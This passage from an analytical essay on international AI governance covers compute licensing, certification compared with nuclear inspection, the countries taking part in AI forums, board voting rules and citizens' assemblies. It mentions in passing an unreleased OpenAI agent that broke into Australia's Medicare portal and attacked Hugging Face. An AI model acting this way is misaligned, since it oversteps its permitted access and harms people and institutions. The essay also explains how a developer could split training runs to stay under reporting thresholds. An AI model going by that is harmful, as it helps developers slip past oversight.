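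A developer in an uncertified country does not need to import chips if it can rent them abroad. If the state where those chips are located is certified, its licensing rules should stop the operator from serving an unlicensed developer. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose identity checks on customers and a global register of computing equipment. They want governments to be able to halt large training runs, and one of them belongs to the campaign group PauseAI.

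A developer could avoid notice by splitting its work among cloud companies. If it divided a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP equally among 20 of them, each would handle 5 × 10²⁴, below a reporting threshold of 10²⁵. Training across distant data centres is slower and technically harder, but not impossible. To detect the split, regulators would have to compare customer records across borders, which would increase the risk to privacy.

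International rules on aviation and shipping also largely exempt military aircraft and warships. This does limited harm to civilian safety, because airlines do not carry passengers in military aircraft. A military exemption matters more for AI, since an army and a company can use the same model and chips. Trager and colleagues reply that private companies do most frontier development, and that governments could test monitoring methods on civilian AI before applying them to armed forces. This is a sensible start, but it leaves military projects without outside checks until governments agree to extend monitoring to them.

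International rules may also change too slowly. ICAO typically takes about two years to adopt a new standard, and AI models can change greatly in that time. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use technology, and every member must agree to a change. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has used this rule to block updates to the control lists.

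Some laws already allow faster changes. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that the European Commission can update the computing threshold in the EU's AI law without full parliamentary approval. They suggest lowering a threshold when a new model matches an older one's performance with less computing. If the new model needed a quarter as much, the threshold could fall to a quarter of its previous level. A parliament could approve that formula in advance, which would leave officials less discretion than a general power to change the rules. However, the formula would work only as well as the tests used to compare models, and those tests could miss a new kind of danger.

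Large states may be the hardest obstacle, because the penalty is weakest against them and an AI certifier would need it most there. In 2016 FATF's assessors rated the United States non-compliant with the standard on revealing who owns companies, but FATF never put it on the grey list. FATF does not simply serve American interests, since Zerden notes that Morse found at least 18 official US allies among the countries it had listed. Still, by Insight Threat Intelligence's count, only three of the countries listed in June 2025 were in the Global North. Lagarda and Verastegui also found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies.

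Other countries have some leverage even over large states because a few companies dominate the chip supply chain. American developers depend on chips made mostly by Taiwan's TSMC, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. Cutting off these supplies could put more pressure on the United States than banning imports of American AI services, but the United States could retaliate, for example by withholding its chip designs and models.

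A chip embargo would also take effect slowly, because chips already delivered keep working. If developers elsewhere doubled their computing power every year while an excluded country's stayed the same, the country's computing power relative to theirs would fall to an eighth of its starting level after three years. But the country could still train any model it could have trained before the embargo, and better methods would let it train more capable ones. China is also developing its own chip industry, and American export controls since October 2022 have given it more reason to do so. An embargo might keep a large state from leading the field without making its existing laboratories any safer.

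### What direct inspection missed in Iraq and North Korea

Direct inspection would reduce the need to trust national regulators, but it has also had serious failures. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and found no diversion of material. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly developing ways to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha, one of the sites they visited. The inspectors learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council required it to accept much wider inspections. This failure was one reason the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997.

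In North Korea, by contrast, the inspectors discovered a false declaration. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation two years earlier. The agency's analysis of samples indicated that it had separated plutonium more than once. The agency asked to inspect two sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. Years of negotiation slowed the programme for a time, but North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and later tested a bomb.

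The inspectors had failed to detect Iraq's programme, but in North Korea governments failed to act effectively on what the inspectors had found. Enforcement was also limited against Syria, which Wasil and colleagues recount used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections. The other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention responded by suspending some of Syria's rights and privileges, a mild penalty for such an offence.

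Wasil and colleagues conclude from their case studies that inspection is essential, but Hoffman and colleagues found that oversight procedures made no measurable difference. North Korea's case suggests that both can be right, because inspection can be necessary for a treaty to work and still achieve little when governments do not act on what inspectors find.

Certification would probably have done even worse against Iraq. Assessors could have read its laws and interviewed its nuclear officials, but those officials answered to the government that was hiding the programme. Certification might have an advantage in a case like North Korea's if trade penalties followed automatically, without a Security Council vote, although a government that is already isolated has little trade to lose.

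National regulators are better placed to catch ordinary negligence by companies, because a regulator with staff at a laboratory every week would probably notice more than foreign inspectors who visited twice a year. International inspectors are most useful where the government itself might be cheating, or where rival governments do not trust each other's regulators.

### Which risks certification could reduce

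Whether certification would help depends mainly on whether the government wants its rules to work. Nobody has yet tried the scheme on AI, so the estimates below are judgements based on comparisons with finance, aviation, shipping and arms control.

| Risk | Likely effect of certification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Careless companies under a weak but willing regulator | Useful reduction | The state can get advice and has a reason to improve |
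| A company that moves to a lax country | Some reduction | It could lose customers and new chips, but would keep the chips it has |
| An unreleased agent that attacks foreign computers | Some reduction, if licences cover internal tests | The home regulator could require containment and reporting |
| Theft of a model | Some reduction beforehand, little afterwards | Security rules cannot recall a copy |
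| Misuse of published weights | Little after publication | Anyone may already have a copy |
| A secret or military project | Little | The government controls or conceals the evidence |
| A danger that the shared tests cannot detect | None, and possibly an increase | Every certified state may make the same mistake |

The incident in Australia most closely resembles the case of the unreleased agent. A certified American regulator might have required OpenAI to contain its agent during internal work and to report the breach within days. But if the licence covered only models offered to the public, certification would probably have made no difference.

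Certification should be most effective against careless companies in countries whose regulators are willing but inexperienced. Assessors could identify powers the regulators lack, help train their staff and return to check whether companies had changed their practices.

Detecting a government's secret project would require intelligence from other countries and inspectors with wide access. Even then, discovery might depend on a defector or an opposition group, as it did in the Soviet Union and Iran. A certifier could help by accepting confidential reports from engineers and passing credible ones to governments, as long as its own staff could not reveal who made them.

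## Who speaks for people affected by another country's decisions?

An international certifier would make choices for people in many countries, including how much risk a developer may impose on foreigners. The all-affected principle would give those people a say. But so far, most of their governments have had little part in writing international rules on AI, and the people themselves have had almost none.

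### How many countries take part

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, contains the most widely quoted count of countries taking part in international AI initiatives. It covers seven initiatives outside the United Nations: the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Seven countries took part in all seven, and 118 of the UN's 193 members took part in none.

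The figure of seven is less informative than it seems, because only G7 members could join the G7 statement, so no more than seven countries could have taken part in all seven initiatives. Two other countries joined the remaining six, so the number would be nine without the G7 statement. The count also leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which nearly 200 countries adopted, according to *US Delegation Heads to India AI Summit Intent on ‘Domination’* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026).

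The absence of 118 countries is harder to dismiss. They included 48 of 54 in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but none of the 29 in the Western group. Draft slides by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence list nine of the 118 among the top 60 AI nations. Most of the others had little AI industry to regulate, but an AI agent can still enter a hospital's computers in a country with no AI companies.

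*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by the China-based World Internet Conference, gives a newer count. It cites an index of 40 countries, six of which had signed all five of the main international declarations on AI safety. The UN count covered different countries and declarations, so comparing the two does not show whether participation rose or fell.

Later summits attracted more signatures. RPC's *Part 4*, a law firm's guide, reports that 60 countries signed the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not. A year later the New Delhi declaration had 91 signatories, including some international organisations, but it refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines", according to Asianet Newsable's *New Delhi AI Declaration grows to 91 signatories with 3 new nations* (2026).

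Participation is much narrower in the Council of Europe's legally binding convention. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, found that none of the poorer or historically marginalised countries they studied had signed it by July 2025, although Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay had helped draft it. None of the eleven non-member states that negotiated the text was African, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

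Okolo and Raji argue that signing an agreement that others have drafted is a poor substitute for helping to write it. A country that wants to join GPAI, for example, must accept OECD principles that it may have had no part in drafting. Trade unions and civil society groups have even less influence there. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, they can speak in GPAI's plenary, its main working body, but only as non-voting observers.

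### Who sits where in late 2026

The United Nations has the broadest membership but the least power over developers. Mills (2026) reports in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* that the UN's scientific panel began a three-year term on 12 February. In September the panel published a first brief on safety and the loss of human control. Voters cannot remove the panel's members, which seems reasonable for scientists who only assess evidence. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every member state can speak, will hold its second meeting in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

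By contrast, the dialogue that the United States and China announced in September could change what most leading developers do, if the two countries agreed, but nobody there represents Australians or people in any other country. Congress can at least question American officials about what they offered, while Chinese citizens have no comparable way to question theirs.

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal for international control of frontier AI. Its first supporters included the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026), and by late October it had more than 30 supporters. They want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control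 of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026).

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the appeal creates no agency and binds nobody. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. Australia was, so its voters can ask their prime minister what he has done about it. But Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates also signed, and their citizens cannot vote their leaders out in a free election.

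China's World AI Cooperation Organization has grown faster. It began in July with 29 signatories, including Russia, Brazil, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). It later reached 38. Some countries that other forums had left out are founding members, though an unelected government leads the organisation.

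| Forum | Who takes part | Can it bind anyone? | Who can hold the participants to account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | No | The General Assembly, when it makes new appointments |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with outside groups | No | Parliaments and voters, in countries with free elections |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Only themselves, if they reach an agreement | Congress and American voters; no free electorate in China |
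| Leaders' call | More than 30 political leaders | No | Parliaments and voters, for the elected leaders |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Ten states | A declaration normally needs a treaty or new laws to bind anyone | The ten states' own legislatures |
| Geneva AI Summit, 21–22 June 2027 | Governments, probably with companies and researchers | Unlikely, since earlier summits produced voluntary texts | Parliaments and voters, in countries with free elections |

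In nearly every row, a citizen's only route is through a national government. Natorski (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Companies and campaigners attend many international meetings on AI, but states still set the agenda, negotiate and carry out the results.

Some companies nevertheless get a hearing that most governments would want. Aguirre (2026) reports in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Hugging Face had been a victim of OpenAI's agents, so one injured party did speak, but the Security Council would invite few other victims to do so.

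### One proposal under four voting rules

If governments create an AI agency, the distribution of votes on its board could matter as much as its formal powers. Suppose the agency has 40 member states and votes on a rule requiring developers to contain experimental agents before connecting them to the internet. Two members host the leading developers, 8 have a sizeable AI industry, and 30 have very little. The two leading states oppose the rule, the 8 split evenly, and 24 of the 30 support it.

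If each state has one vote, as in the UN General Assembly, the rule passes by 28 to 12. A small country such as Barbados then has as much say as India.

Votes could instead depend on capability, measured here by each country's share of computing power. The International Monetary Fund similarly ties votes to economic size, and the United States holds about 16.5 per cent of them, enough to block decisions that need 85 per cent. In the AI agency, the two leading states might have 45 and 20 per cent of the votes, the next eight 4 per cent each and the other thirty 0.1 per cent each. The rule's supporters, four of the eight and 24 of the thirty, would then have only 4 × 4 + 24 × 0.1 = 18.4 per cent of the votes, and the rule would fail badly.

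A 15-seat board on the IAEA's model might reserve six seats for the most advanced states and let the other members elect the remaining nine. If the two leading states and two other advanced states vote against a rule, it still passes by nine to six if the last two advanced states and seven of the elected members vote for it.

The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, gives votes to organisations and individuals instead of governments. Its members belong to an economic, a social or an environmental chamber. Each chamber has a third of the total vote, divided equally between members from richer and poorer countries. An AI agency could have chambers for governments, developers and public-interest groups, each with a third of the vote. A rule supported by 70 per cent of the governments, 35 per cent of the developers and 90 per cent of the public-interest groups would then have 65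 per cent support overall.

| Voting rule | Support | Simple majority | Two-thirds majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 70% | Passes | Passes |
| Votes weighted by capability | 18.4% | Fails | Fails |
| Reserved and elected seats | 60% | Passes | Fails |
| Three equal chambers | 65% | Passes | Fails |

If the rule needed a majority in every chamber, the developers could block it alone. Someone must also decide who may join each chamber. Companies and established charities can apply, but people whose records an agent might one day steal have no organisation, and nobody elected the charities that would claim to speak for them.

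Weighting votes by capability gives most control to the countries that create most of the risk. Its one advantage is that the states that must enforce a rule will usually have agreed to it. Under one state, one vote, 28 countries could pass the containment rule and the two that matter most could ignore it. Sam Altman's proposal would give the leading state even more control. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) describes it as a forum led by Washington that would set global standards and make access to the technology depend on following them. Görgen, an adviser in the Brazilian government, objects that such institutions would serve their members and leave other countries to manage the consequences.

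Reserved seats look like the best compromise for binding rules, but an agency doesn't need the same majority for every decision. A quarter of the members, or ten states in the example, could have the right to demand an inquiry into an incident and receive written answers from the country where the developer is based. This right would have helped Australia more than a vote on standards, because after the Medicare breach it mainly lacked information. A leading state would also find it harder to describe the right as foreign control, since an inquiry cannot order a company to do anything.

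More seats for poorer countries would not necessarily produce stricter rules. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects speeches from the General Assembly in September. Barbados wanted every state to have a chance to shape the rules, and Türkiye called for a UN convention. But Nigeria's vice president said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia", and Argentina's president promised not to regulate in advance. Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but warned that a few countries or companies might use a slowdown to control access. The argument for giving poorer countries more seats therefore rests on fairness, not on an expectation of stricter rules.

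### What people say they want

OpenAI writes that "society must answer" the question of how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but it names no body that could answer for society. Surveys give some idea of what people would accept.

In *Public Opinion on Institutional Designs for the United Nations* (2022), Farsan Ghassim, Mathias Koenig-Archibugi and Luis Cabrera asked people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States to choose between possible versions of the UN. They randomly varied features such as whether the UN's decisions were binding and who chose its representatives. This let them measure how much each feature raised or lowered support, which they could not have done with a single question about "UN reform". On the whole, respondents were open to a UN with more authority and liked designs in which citizens directly elected some of the representatives.

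Ghassim and Markus Pauli tested support for a more radical idea, world government, in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (2024), with more than 42,000 respondents in 17 countries. They randomly varied the description of the world government. Support was higher when it was described as democratic, or as dealing only with global issues such as climate change. In every country except the United States, most people favoured a world government that was both democratic and limited to global issues.

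These results weaken the claim that ordinary people reject any authority above the state. They are much weaker evidence that people would obey such an authority after their own country had been outvoted, because agreeing with a short description did not require them to give anything up. Respondents in China and Russia may also have been careful about what they told a pollster. The American exception matters a great deal for AI because a world body would need the cooperation of the country where most of the leading developers are based.

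### Citizens' assemblies on AI

In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lottery spend time with experts and make recommendations. Unlike a survey, an assembly shows what people think after hearing the arguments. It also doesn't require a world election.

Belgium organised a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, while it held the presidency of the EU's Council. Sixty randomly chosen people met over three weekends and presented their views on European AI policy to the authorities. EU negotiators had already agreed the text of the AI law, so the panel could at most influence how officials would apply it. Nobody had to follow its advice.

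Taiwan's experience is more encouraging. In March 2024 an assembly of about 450 people met online in small groups to discuss fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate famous people. That July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that required platforms to check who was paying for advertisements. The government already wanted to act, so the assembly may have changed the details and speed of the law more than the decision to pass one. The assembly also had a legislature that could turn its advice into law, which no global assembly would have.

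Companies have also run exercises of this kind. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. The same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, and later added one of the principles, respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. The exercise therefore had a real but small effect on a product. In both cases the company chose the question and decided what to do with the answer. Bohman would say that the participants could respond to the agenda but not set it.

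A worldwide lottery is possible, since organisers used one to choose 100 people for a Global Assembly on climate change in 2021. But most countries would have no members in a group that small. Australia has about 0.33 per cent of the world's population, so a purely random group of 100 would have a 1 − (0.9967)¹⁰⁰, or about 28 per cent, chance of including at least one Australian. A group of 1,000 would include about three on average. Even then, participants from authoritarian countries might be unable to speak freely or go home safely.

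An assembly could still help with questions about values that experts have no special right to settle, such as how much risk to accept for faster medical research. An AI agency could be required to publish a reasoned reply to each of the assembly's recommendations and send it to national parliaments. This would give the assembly modest but definite influence without letting a hundred randomly chosen people make law for everyone else.

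### Using markets instead of votes

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers admit only companies that accept audits and testing, which could let people outside the leading AI states influence developers sooner. PYMNTS reports that they also want these countries to share testing facilities, jointly fund safety institutes and build a common system for reporting incidents. They want the group to agree on a safety agenda before the Geneva summit, including limits that no developer may cross.

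Countries have more leverage over a developer when they act together. Suppose a developer earns $60 billion a year and obeying the rules would cost it $2 billion. A country that provides 1 per cent of the revenue can threaten to withhold only $600 million, so the developer would lose less by leaving that market than by obeying. A coalition that provides a quarter of the revenue can threaten to withhold $15 billion, well above the cost of obeying. The countries named in the plan (India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members) produce somewhat more than a quarter of the world's economic output, although their share of spending on AI could be lower.

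A country can give its people a voice by setting conditions on companies that sell there, and it does not need permission from Washington or Beijing to do so. In democracies, the officials who set the conditions would answer to voters at home, and courts could review their decisions. The conditions could also cover unreleased agents if they applied to everything a company does, including its internal tests, and not only to the products it sells. To keep selling chatbots in Germany, OpenAI might then have had to contain the agent that entered the Medicare portal.

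Conditions on access would give Australians some leverage over OpenAI's conduct, but no representation in the American decision about what the company may do. Because the conditions would bind foreign companies, those companies should be able to comment on drafts and appeal if they are refused access.

The coalition might be hard to assemble. Asianet Newsable's list of early supporters of the September appeal does not include India, Japan, South Korea or Brazil, though the list may be incomplete. India's foreign minister told the General Assembly that each nation had a right to shape its own AI ecosystem, and Brazil has joined the Chinese-led organisation.

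The United States can also reward countries that stay out. In June the G7 discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* describes a draft State Department letter, still unsent when the article appeared, that would warn 35 partner countries away from "duplicative initiatives". A government that depends on American models might value that access above a safety rule, particularly if it doubts that its partners would keep to the rule.

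Small and poor countries would gain the least. Barbados's market is too small to give it much leverage over a developer, and a developer that obeyed European conditions would protect Barbadians only where their interests happened to match those of Europeans. A coalition could reduce this problem by letting any affected country, member or not, report an incident and require the shared testing centre to investigate. It could also pay for the experts such a country would need to present its case. Without such provisions, middle powers would be making decisions for other countries, much as they object to Washington and Beijing doing.
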